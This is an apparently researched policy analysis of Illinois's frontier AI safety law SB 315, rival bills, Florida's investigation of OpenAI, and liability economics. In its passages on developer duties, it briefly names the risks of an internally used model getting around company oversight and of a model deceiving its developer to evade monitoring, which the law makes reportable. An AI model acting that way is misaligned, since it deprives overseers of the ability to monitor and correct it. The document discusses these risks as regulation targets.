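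In April, Illinois senators held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes private talks alongside the hearings that included OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in Springfield. After the talks, Edly-Allen supported SB 315 instead of her bill with child protections. She attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations.

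She didn't say whose red lines they were. They are unlikely to be Anthropic's, at least on child protection, because the company also supported Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, the stricter House bill that kept those rules.

Senate President Don Harmon filed SB 315 in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", and it had sat idle since that April, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Reviving it saved time because it had already cleared a committee. Edly-Allen filed the first amendment on May 11, and the Senate Executive Committee approved it 13 to 0 two days later. On May 21 the full Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill 52 to 5.

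Some of those amendments addressed a complaint by John Curran, the senate's Republican leader, who had told the committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Schweikert reported that the later amendments specified who could carry out an audit and what it had to include. They also delayed some deadlines from 2027 to 2028. The state's emergency agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had contributed recommendations or requests.

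The House passed the bill on May 27 by 110 votes to 0. Didech, its House sponsor, said it "enacts critical protections against the most catastrophic risks", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Curran and Cunningham both signed on as chief co-sponsors the same day, so the sponsor of the liability shield also co-sponsored the law, which does not include one.

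Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling, because many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. The industry was more divided than his remark suggests, since two of its leading companies had endorsed the bill.

### What the companies said they wanted

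OpenAI announced its support in May, when Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, praised the legislature's efforts "to advance frontier AI safety through SB 315". After the signing, she wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that the state "will not have to rely on companies simply asserting that they have complied".

Later that month, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed what OpenAI thinks every state should require: a published safety framework, incident reports, and "independent, objective audits". He warned against "policy creep" beyond these and thought federal experts should handle highly technical reviews and national security questions.

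Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which fought OpenAI over California's law, had expected the company to push for an Illinois law without audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that he was pleasantly surprised, and that he said its approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after some haphazard lobbying elsewhere.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support the bill. Lehane told Politico that he had modeled his plan on the technology industry's success with state privacy laws, which were nearly identical from state to state. Privacy advocates disliked those laws because they kept people from suing over violations, as SB 315 also does. OpenAI's support may be sincere, but the bill would also give it predictable rules and no new lawsuits in exchange for an annual audit.

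Anthropic lobbyist James Hartmann told the Senate Executive Committee that his company also supported SB 315. But according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's own Advanced AI Framework goes beyond transparency and independent evaluation to give governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Under SB 315, Illinois officials can seek a penalty after a violation, but they can't block a release on the grounds that they think the model is dangerous.

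Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework mainly for the federal government but encourages states to adapt the recommendations to their capacity and authority. The company acknowledges that it is "more confident about some parts of this framework than others". Of the Illinois bills, SB 3261 came closer to the proposal because it would have prohibited releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

### What developers must do

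The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, uses SB 3261's definition of catastrophic risk, including its threshold of more than 50 people. Both exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form elsewhere. The act would not have covered the Tallahassee shooting, which was far below the threshold and involved none of the listed weapons.

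The computing threshold for frontier developers is the same here as in SB 3261. To count as large, a frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including revenue from its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner). Most of the duties fall on large developers.

From January 1, 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer identifies models that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it takes both into account before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover cybersecurity, outside evaluators, incident response, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

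The act sets no minimum standard for any of this. A developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a safety threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have failed the old one, and critics might not see the justification until after the release.

**Reports on new models.** From January 1, 2027, every frontier developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security summaries of any assessments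 of risk from models they use internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

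These deadlines are much shorter than SB 3261's usual 15 days, but they apply to fewer events. SB 3261 would have required a developer to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while SB 315 covers a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, the developer would have no duty to report the theft as such until somebody got hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

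The act treats loss of control over a model in the same way. It does require a report without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach of Hugging Face that Florida cited against OpenAI in September is not known to have physically injured anyone. OpenAI would probably have to report a similar breach in Illinois next year only if it involved this kind of deception.

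From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the state's cost of running the program. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The state can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file.

Developers may not punish employees who work on safety incidents for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and monthly updates on the company's response.

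### The audit

A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. If one of the auditor's employees has a conflict of interest, the audit report must disclose it, but the act doesn't bar that employee from working on the audit.

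The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's section on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor writes a report on any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how well the developer's internal controls work.

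Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois officials also get the redacted copy, but if they ask for access to the report, the act still lets the developer withhold trade secrets and other sensitive material. SB 3261 didn't require publication, but it let the attorney general read the full report. The best rule would require publication and also give the attorney general full access, because the public can't judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing, but a state official could.

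The larger limitation is that nobody has to judge whether the framework is any good. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but calls the audit relatively modest, because it verifies that a developer followed its own framework and doesn't evaluate the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The center also says that several developers make commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that they "may" seek outside advice, which holds whether or not they seek it.

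SB 3261 would have addressed this by requiring its auditor to list every part of the plan that was too unclear to check. Edly-Allen could have kept that clause in SB 315 without anyone having to agree on what a safe model is, so dropping it is harder to defend than dropping the ban on unreasonable risk.

### Penalties and lawsuits

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, skipping the audit, failing to report an incident, and breaking its own framework. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but these penalties don't apply to them.

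SB 315 creates no private right of action, so victims can't sue a developer for violating it. But the act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so a family that could sue for negligence or a defective product before the act can still do so. Complying with the act, including by publishing the required documents, is not in itself a defense to such a suit.

In the hypothetical attack on the Chicago train station, the developer had tested its chemical weapons filter only in English, and its published protocol didn't mention languages. Under SB 315, the attorney general would probably have no case over the lack of testing in other languages, because the developer had followed its own framework. But the families of the 120 dead could sue for negligence, which SB 3444 would have prevented.

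Suppose instead that the framework had promised to test the filter in every language the model supported. The developer would have had to list those languages at release, and an auditor could have compared the list with the test records and might have found the gap before the attacker did. If the developer had ignored the auditor's report, the families would have had written evidence of what it knew. Illinois courts also generally treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence, although a developer would argue that the clause on private suits rules that out here.

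The three bills compare as follows.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Returned to committee on May 22 | Sponsor switched to SB 315 | Became law on July 6 |
| Main companies covered | Developers of models using over 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue; large chatbot providers | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue |
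| Size of disaster | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Same as SB 3261 |
| Safety document | Voluntary, in return for the shield | Mandatory; must be able to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk | Mandatory from 2028; no minimum standard |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
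| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes; attorney general may read the full report | Yes, from 2028; developer publishes a redacted report |
| Rules on child safety | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum main penalty | None | $1 million per violation; $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
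| Victims' lawsuits | Blocked for critical harms unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Not mentioned | No new right to sue; existing claims remain |

### California and New York

Illinois copied most of SB 315 from laws that California and New York had passed in 2025. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState. All three require published frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York has the same two levels of penalty as Illinois, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

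Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory audit as the most notable Illinois addition. New York's legislature had earlier passed an audit requirement in the original version of its law, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois kept its audit with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that Illinois reserves AI regulation for the state, so Chicago can't write its own rules for frontier models.

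### Can anyone do these audits?

The trade association NetChoice made the fullest case against the bill, in a letter to the House Executive Committee the day before the final vote. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that companies can't comply with the audit requirement, because frontier model safety has no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but this field has none. A developer could face a penalty of up to $3 million for failing to obtain an audit that nobody offers. NetChoice wanted legislators to remove the audit requirement, or at least to commission a study first and delay the requirement until the standards and auditors existed.

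TechNet, another industry group, maintained the same objection after the amendments satisfied Curran. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told senators that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

Edly-Allen answered that the state needs "outside reporting rather than reporting from within". The NYU center argues that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will encourage firms to develop the expertise. It adds that checking whether a company keeps its own promises is much easier than deciding whether its model is safe, and that accounting firms already do similar work when they report on whether a company follows its stated security controls.

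The reply is convincing about whether audits are feasible but less convincing about their quality. Many firms could confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised, but far fewer could judge whether it ran them properly, and many people with that skill work for the developers or want to. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but professional bodies and regulators can discipline them, and SB 315 creates neither for AI auditors.

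California's legislature took up that problem over the summer and by September had passed two bills: SB 813, on designating qualified independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, on registration and independence rules for AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed both while they were on their way to the governor. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported, and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

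NetChoice also objected to the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk" in SB 3261, asking whether a 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. That is a fair question, but SB 315 as enacted contains neither the phrase nor the child safety rules that NetChoice criticized in its letter. NetChoice's complaint about "meaningful" human oversight does apply to SB 315, because the enacted definition of catastrophic risk includes those words.

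### Startups and the patchwork

Only firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to hire an auditor, and a company that size can afford a lawyer. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers or none. He said of the threshold that, as AI grows, "$500 million dollars in revenue is actually not that much money". He may be right that the law will cover more companies each year, but all of them will have more than $500 million in revenue.

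His other worry has more substance. A startup might adapt a frontier model that somebody else has trained and released. The act counts the computing used in the original training as well as in later changes, so the startup could arguably become a frontier developer after a small amount of work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on May 19, had a clause on who was responsible for modified models, but the enacted text does not. At worst, though, a small startup would have to publish a basic report, disclose incidents and protect its whistleblowers. It would not need an audit or face the act's million-dollar penalties.

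Kudon also complained that Illinois had broken an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. OpenAI had made this patchwork argument in favor of SB 3444, but here it was on the other side. An audit requirement doesn't conflict with anything in California or New York law. A developer can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest version of each rule, though this costs more than meeting the loosest.

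The argument would be stronger if ten states each demanded a different kind of audit. OpenAI has tried to prevent that by supporting independent audits in a Massachusetts bill as well. SB 315 also lets a developer comply by following a federal standard the state has designated, but only if the standard includes equivalent audits and incident reports.

### Whether the penalties are too small

Other critics think the law is too weak. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could owe it, and would be negligible for Anthropic. A developer that expected to earn tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model a week early could violate its framework, pay the maximum penalty and still profit.

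Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls SB 315 "not a particularly burdensome bill" and cites the two companies' endorsements as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. It also describes the law as meaningfully stronger than its predecessors. Both descriptions are accurate, though the law compares well partly because its predecessors were weak.

O'Leary described the penalties as part of "real accountability". The sponsors put more weight on disclosure, which is the better defense of the law. A published audit that found a broken promise could drive away a developer's customers, give plaintiffs' lawyers a starting point for lawsuits, and embarrass executives who had told the public that everything was fine. Disclosure won't have these effects if the promises are too vague to break, and the act lets developers choose the wording.

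Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that the bill reflected what lawmakers thought was politically achievable. He called it a positive development but a low baseline, and worried that modest standards could "get locked in as the long-term norm". From January 2029, the state's emergency agency must send the governor and legislature an annual report on AI incidents, including any changes to the law it recommends. The first report will be due after only one year of audits, some of which may be unfinished because the act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor's report.

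## How far the Florida investigation influenced state lawmaking

On April 9, 2026, James Uthmeier announced his inquiry into OpenAI, and an Illinois Senate subcommittee began two days of hearings on AI bills, including the liability shield in SB 3444. The next day, Miller's (2026) *It's just a bill*, in the Illinois politics newsletter Capitol Fax, relayed Wired's report that OpenAI supported the shield. Three months later, the shield had failed and Illinois had a safety law. This sequence might suggest that Florida's investigation influenced the outcome in Illinois.

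The Florida case could have influenced lawmakers in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. If it led to a bill, somebody must have drafted the bill or an amendment after April 9, and the text or the sponsor should mention the case. If it changed a vote or a company's position, there should be a legislator or executive who switched sides after the investigation began and gave Florida as a reason, at least in private. If it served as an example in debate, a transcript, press release or news report should mention it. Such mentions are the easiest evidence to find but also the weakest, because politicians often cite recent news to support a bill they already wanted.

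### The Illinois bills

The investigation can't have caused the main Illinois bills. Senators introduced their bills two months before Florida announced the investigation, and Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz filed HB 5044, the chatbot liability bill, on February 4, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026).

Illinois legislators do not seem to have rewritten SB 315 in response to the Florida investigation. The May amendments dealt with matters such as auditors' qualifications, trade secrets, fees and deadlines. The law covers only disasters several times larger than the Tallahassee shooting, so it was not written to prevent similar shootings.

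One Illinois proposal does resemble the Florida case. Under a bill from Gong-Gershowitz, chatbots would be liable if they became "an asset used by a criminal to commit wrongdoing", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *State lawmakers want to rein in artificial intelligence* (2026). The article appeared on May 12, three weeks after Florida's investigation became criminal, but it doesn't mention Florida or give the bill's number. A dated draft would show whether the provision came before the criminal investigation. If the bill was HB 5044, it probably did, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5044* (2026) lists no action after March 27, when the bill went back to the House Rules Committee. If Gong-Gershowitz drafted the provision later, for an amendment or a new bill, the Florida investigation may have given her the idea.

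### What Illinois legislators cited instead

At the April hearings, the people who wanted stricter rules talked mostly about children. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican whose bill would hold companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information causes physical or financial harm, told the subcommittee about children who had killed themselves after using AI companions. Their families had settled with the companies out of court, Cutinello reported. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said at least seven families had sued over such deaths, and he also brought up biological weapons and cyberattacks. Senator Rachel Ventura was worried about biased screening of job and housing applicants.

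Schweikert (2026), in *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*, reports that Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the safety bills, compared AI to social media, which she thought legislators had failed to control in time. In the same article, Andrew Cunningham of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce (not Senator Bill Cunningham, the shield's sponsor) argued that people who misuse AI already face consequences under existing state laws. Florida's investigation of OpenAI under existing law would have illustrated his point, but neither Cutinello nor Schweikert reports anyone mentioning Florida.

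That is unsurprising for the first day of the hearings, which was also the day of Uthmeier's announcement. It is more telling that neither Axios nor The Center Square mentions Florida in its report on the House hearing on May 4, when the investigation had been criminal for almost two weeks and was national news. Legislators were discussing HB 5044, and the Tallahassee families' difficulties in court would have been an obvious argument for the bill. Instead, Representative Daniel Didech spoke of users who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). The state attorney general's office relied on cases of false information, The Center Square reported.

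The Chicago Sun-Times attributed both parties' interest in regulation to the growing number of cases in which chatbots had pushed troubled teenagers toward self-harm or suicide. It quoted Didech saying that chatbot self-regulation "has failed" and that these products had "resulted in the death of children".

The sponsors' public case for SB 315 didn't depend on Florida either. When the bill passed the senate, Edly-Allen called AI the "Wild Wild West", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. She told Moore that legislators had to hurry because ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had taken four and a half years.

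Florida is unlikely to have been a major argument, because several reporters would all have had to miss it. Someone may well have mentioned it, since news reports leave out most of what people say at a hearing and the senate covered nearly 50 bills in two days. Children's suicides were probably also a better example for the sponsors. A child who dies after confiding in a chatbot is plainly a victim, while sponsors citing the Florida case would have to explain how a company can share the blame for someone else's murders. Illinois Democrats may also have been reluctant to borrow an argument from a Republican attorney general.

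The journalist Tangermann opened his article on the Illinois liability shield, *OpenAI Backing Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths*, with Uthmeier's inquiry. (He described the two people killed as students, but both worked on the campus.) His readers learned about the shooting and the shield together, although the shield wouldn't have applied to a shooting of that size. This is the clearest use of the Florida case in the argument over an Illinois bill, and it shows how the case could have weakened support for the shield without any legislator mentioning it.

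### OpenAI's change of position

If the Florida case changed anything in Illinois, it was probably OpenAI's position on the liability shield. The company disavowed the shield about three weeks after Florida's investigation became criminal, and only days after Vandana Joshi sued it over her husband's death. A company that prosecutors are investigating over a mass shooting has good reason to avoid being seen asking for protection from lawsuits over mass deaths.

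The only evidence that the investigation had an influence is the timing, and other events fit the timing as well. Before the investigation became criminal, Anthropic had already opposed the shield, and experts had told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass. In the same article, eight days after Florida announced its inquiry, an OpenAI spokesperson still spoke warmly of the company's work on state safety laws and didn't disown the shield. By mid-May, Illinois senators had also unveiled SB 315, which OpenAI could support instead.

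OpenAI's own explanation, which Miller quoted on May 15 in another post with the same title, points to criticism of the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer complained that people had misread the company's silence, which suggests that OpenAI was aware of critics' outrage at what the bill would do to disaster victims. She may have left out other reasons, since a company under criminal investigation would be unlikely to volunteer that the investigation had affected its lobbying.

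A Capitol Fax reader offered a more cynical explanation in a comment on that post. He thought the technology press didn't understand that people file bills with "best-case-scenario language" to create room for negotiation. If he was right, OpenAI may always have expected to give up the shield. The final law gives victims no new right to sue, which would be a reasonable trade for the shield. But Schweikert credits that clause and the other late amendments to requests and recommendations from groups other than OpenAI.

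The criticism and the bill's poor prospects are enough to explain OpenAI's change of position. The available evidence suggests at most that the Florida investigation may have made an unpopular position more embarrassing. Internal messages at OpenAI, or an account from someone who took part in the decision, could show whether the investigation influenced it.

### Better explanations for SB 315

The outrage at the shield helps explain why OpenAI moved, but not where SB 315 came from, because Edly-Allen had filed her safety bills before the shield existed. Most of the bill's text came from the California and New York laws, and Didech told the Chicago Sun-Times that Illinois was "not trying to completely recreate the wheel". Both laws date from 2025, so the Florida investigation can't have influenced Illinois through them.

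States were writing these rules because the federal government had not. Congress had mostly avoided the subject, and an order President Trump signed in December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI but set no national safety rules. Schweikert reported that Illinois lawmakers gave the lack of federal progress as their reason for going ahead, and Pritzker said much the same at the signing.

Lobbying was probably the main reason the final votes on Illinois's SB 315 were so lopsided. Industry lobbyists urged legislators to match the other states' laws, and once OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill, legislators could vote for it without looking hostile to business. Money alone doesn't explain the margin, because AI industry donors had spent millions on "pro-AI" candidates in the midterm primaries with mixed results, yet the Illinois House passed the bill with no votes against it.

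The audit requirement is harder to explain, because it went beyond both models and most of the industry disliked it. But SB 3261 already contained one in February. If Florida had never investigated OpenAI, Illinois would very probably have passed the same law.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

The investigation had a much better chance of influencing Florida's own legislature. Governor Ron DeSantis, who had appointed Uthmeier, was one of the few prominent Republicans who wanted strict state rules on AI, and legislators work a short drive from the campus where the shooting happened.

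The governor's main AI bill, however, predated the investigation. Senator Tom Leek filed SB 482, the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights, on December 22, 2025, according to Martinez's *Mind the Gap*. It would have required a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, one that imitates an emotional relationship. It would also have required chatbots to remind users that they weren't talking to a human. According to WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026), a company that broke the rules would have had 45 days to fix the problem before facing fines of $50,000, and might have owed up to $10,000 to a minor it had recklessly let use a companion chatbot without consent.

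The Florida Senate passed its AI bill 35 to 2 on March 4, but the bill died in the House nine days later (Florida Senate, 2026). A similar House bill, HB 1395, died in a subcommittee the same day. House Speaker Daniel Perez thought the federal government should regulate AI, and in February he said he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech" (Hughes, 2026, *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House*).

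As in Illinois, the debate was mainly about children. FSU College of Law's *AI Governance* describes particular concern about young people's use of AI and unresolved questions about how companies would check users' ages without collecting more private data. The Alligator, a student newspaper in Gainesville, traces part of the push for legislation to the death of Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose mother sued Character Technologies.

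Before the investigation began, Florida passed a narrower law on AI crime. DeSantis signed HB 1159 in March, making offenses involving AI-generated child sexual abuse material a second-degree felony, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state senate had also passed a bill on data centers in February, Hughes reported.

### The same bill after the investigation

In late April, the Florida legislature had a second chance to pass the AI Bill of Rights. This second chance is an unusually good test of the investigation's influence, because the bill and the legislators were the same as in March, but Florida had since opened its criminal investigation of OpenAI.

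The second attempt wasn't a result of the investigation. Leek was already hoping in March for a revival in a special session, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Not dead yet*. DeSantis added AI to a session on congressional districts in a proclamation dated April 15, six days after Uthmeier announced the inquiry and six days before it became criminal. The proclamation (Florida Governor's Office, 2026) refers to harm from AI in general but doesn't name OpenAI or the shooting.

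DeSantis asked for secrecy rules covering "investigations of alleged artificial intelligence harms", which looks like a reference to OpenAI. But the Senate had already attached a public records bill on the attorney general's investigations to SB 482, and that bill had died in March. He was probably just asking for the whole package again.

The Florida case was much more prominent in the debate that followed, where it served as an example. Within days of the announcement that the investigation was criminal, DeSantis referred to the shooting while pressing the House to act, according to Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026). He predicted that voters would ask House members why they were "siding with big tech against the people of this state". Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*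 reports that his allies also used the scrutiny of OpenAI to present AI regulation as a matter of public safety. An earlier Miami Herald article said the investigation had given the push more gravity. But in a video released an hour before the session, DeSantis instead compared technology billionaires to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

The Senate passed the refiled bill, SB 2-D, by 37 votes to 1 on April 28, according to *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026). That was two more votes in favor than in March and one fewer against. The difference is too small to mean much in a chamber of 40 members, and it may only reflect who was present. The House did not advance any AI legislation. WGCU (2026) reported that DeSantis complained that no House member had filed a bill on AI after he added the subject to the session.

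| Florida measure in 2026 | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HB 1159 | AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Signed in March |
| SB 482 | AI Bill of Rights | Passed the senate 35 to 2; died in the House on March 13 |
| HB 1395 | Similar House bill | Died in a subcommittee on March 13 |
| SB 7030 | Secrecy of the attorney general's investigations | Died in the House on March 13 |
| SB 2-D | AI Bill of Rights, refiled | Passed the senate 37 to 1; House refused to consider it |
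| SB 4-D | Secrecy of investigations, refiled | Died in a House subcommittee on April 29 |

Perez gave essentially the same reason in April as before the investigation. In March he referred to the White House's position, according to WUSF (2026). In April he cited Trump's executive order and said the issue was "bigger than just one state". WLRN reported that the Trump administration had contacted him to discourage the bill. He was also in a long feud with Governor DeSantis, whose vaccine proposal the House rejected on the same day.

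The result doesn't prove that House members were indifferent to the shooting, because a president's opposition and a personal feud might have outweighed even a persuasive example. The bill was also a poor response to the shooting. Phoenix Ikner was an adult, so rules on parental consent would not have affected him, and a reminder that ChatGPT wasn't human would hardly have stopped him. Senate President Ben Albritton had said before the session that the new version would be identical to the old one. If senators had wanted to respond to the shooting, they could have added a duty to refuse questions from users who seemed to be planning violence, or to report those users to the police.

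### What may change in 2027

WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) covers Uthmeier's September proposal to create new crimes. The proposal is the clearest case of the investigation leading to a legislative idea, because the office investigating OpenAI also asked for the law. A legislator would still have to file it as a bill.

The House may be more receptive next year. Its new speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent when the term opened in November (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*). He and the new senate president, Jim Boyd, both Republicans, included AI among their priorities for the next two years (Soule, 2026, *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more*).

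This doesn't show that the investigation changed the House's position. In April, Perez had already signaled that Garrison would take up AI if Congress failed to act, and Congress still hasn't passed a law on it. DeSantis, the strongest supporter of the AI Bill of Rights, leaves office in January, before the regular session. A bill on chatbot-related crimes, with a sponsor who cited the Tallahassee case, would be better evidence of influence than another version of SB 482.

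There is little evidence about the investigation's influence in other states. Coverage of the Illinois and Florida debates mentions no bill, hearing or attorney general's action elsewhere that names the investigation, but reporters in Springfield and Tallahassee would have had little reason to report one. OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to Florida for supporting new bills in California, though the company would probably prefer not to discuss the case.

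## Whether liability or safety rules would better prevent catastrophes

Illinois chose safety rules and didn't change victims' existing right to sue, while Florida is relying on a lawsuit and the threat of criminal charges. The prospect of paying damages may make companies almost as careful about ordinary accidents as a safety rule would. It does much less to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has, however much harm it causes.

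Tort liability, the body of law under which victims sue for damages, is America's current default method of governing frontier AI, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025). It gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a van rental company can spend $1,000 on brakes to prevent a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 crash. Without the repair, it expects to pay $5,000 in damages on average, so the repair saves it $4,000. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2000) calls a precaution "cost-justified" when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every such precaution, and officials do not have to identify them.

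### A $50 million precaution

Suppose a frontier developer is worth $2 billion, and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The developer could remove the risk completely by spending $50 million. The expected harm is $200 million, so the precaution is well worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose at most the $2 billion it is worth, which makes its own expected loss $20 million, so it won't spend $50 million to prevent the harm.

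Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) analyzed the problem theoretically in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, using the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage. The utility may spend too little on safety. It may also build a plant that it would not have built if it had to pay for the worst accidents.

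The developer in the example would still pay up to $20 million to remove the risk. A developer worth more than $5 billion would buy the $50 million precaution, because 1 percent of its value is more than the precaution costs. But even a developer worth far more would undervalue precautions against a disaster it could not pay for. Anthropic was raising money in May at a valuation of $900 billion, and a company worth that much could not pay for a catastrophe that cost $9 trillion, as a severe pandemic might.

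### How each rule changes the calculation

A liability shield like the one in SB 3444 reduces the developer's expected loss from $20 million to nothing, provided the developer publishes its documents and isn't reckless. This changes little, since the developer wasn't going to buy the precaution anyway. The shield does more harm when the developer is worth $100 billion, because that company would otherwise expect to lose the full $200 million and would buy the precaution. With the shield, it has no financial reason to, unless skipping the precaution would count as reckless.

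A court would probably find the $2 billion developer negligent for skipping such a worthwhile precaution, so strict liability would add nothing. Shavell found that strict liability can even be the worse rule for companies that can't pay in full. Suppose the only available precaution costs $15 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the developer's expected liability from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the same precaution saves the full $20 million and is worth buying. This assumes that courts can recognize reasonable care in AI development. If they can't, strict liability has the advantage, because it makes developers look for precautions that no judge would think of.

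**Compulsory insurance.** If the developer had to insure itself for the full $20 billion, an insurer would need to charge about $200 million to cover its expected payout. An insurer that could verify the precaution could drop most of that charge, so the developer would save money by spending $50 million on it. But if the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it charges them all the same premium, so they save nothing by being careful. Shavell points out that insurance can then make a company less careful than it was without insurance, when it had its own assets to lose. The developer would still have to decide whether the model was worth releasing at that premium, so the most dangerous models might never be released.

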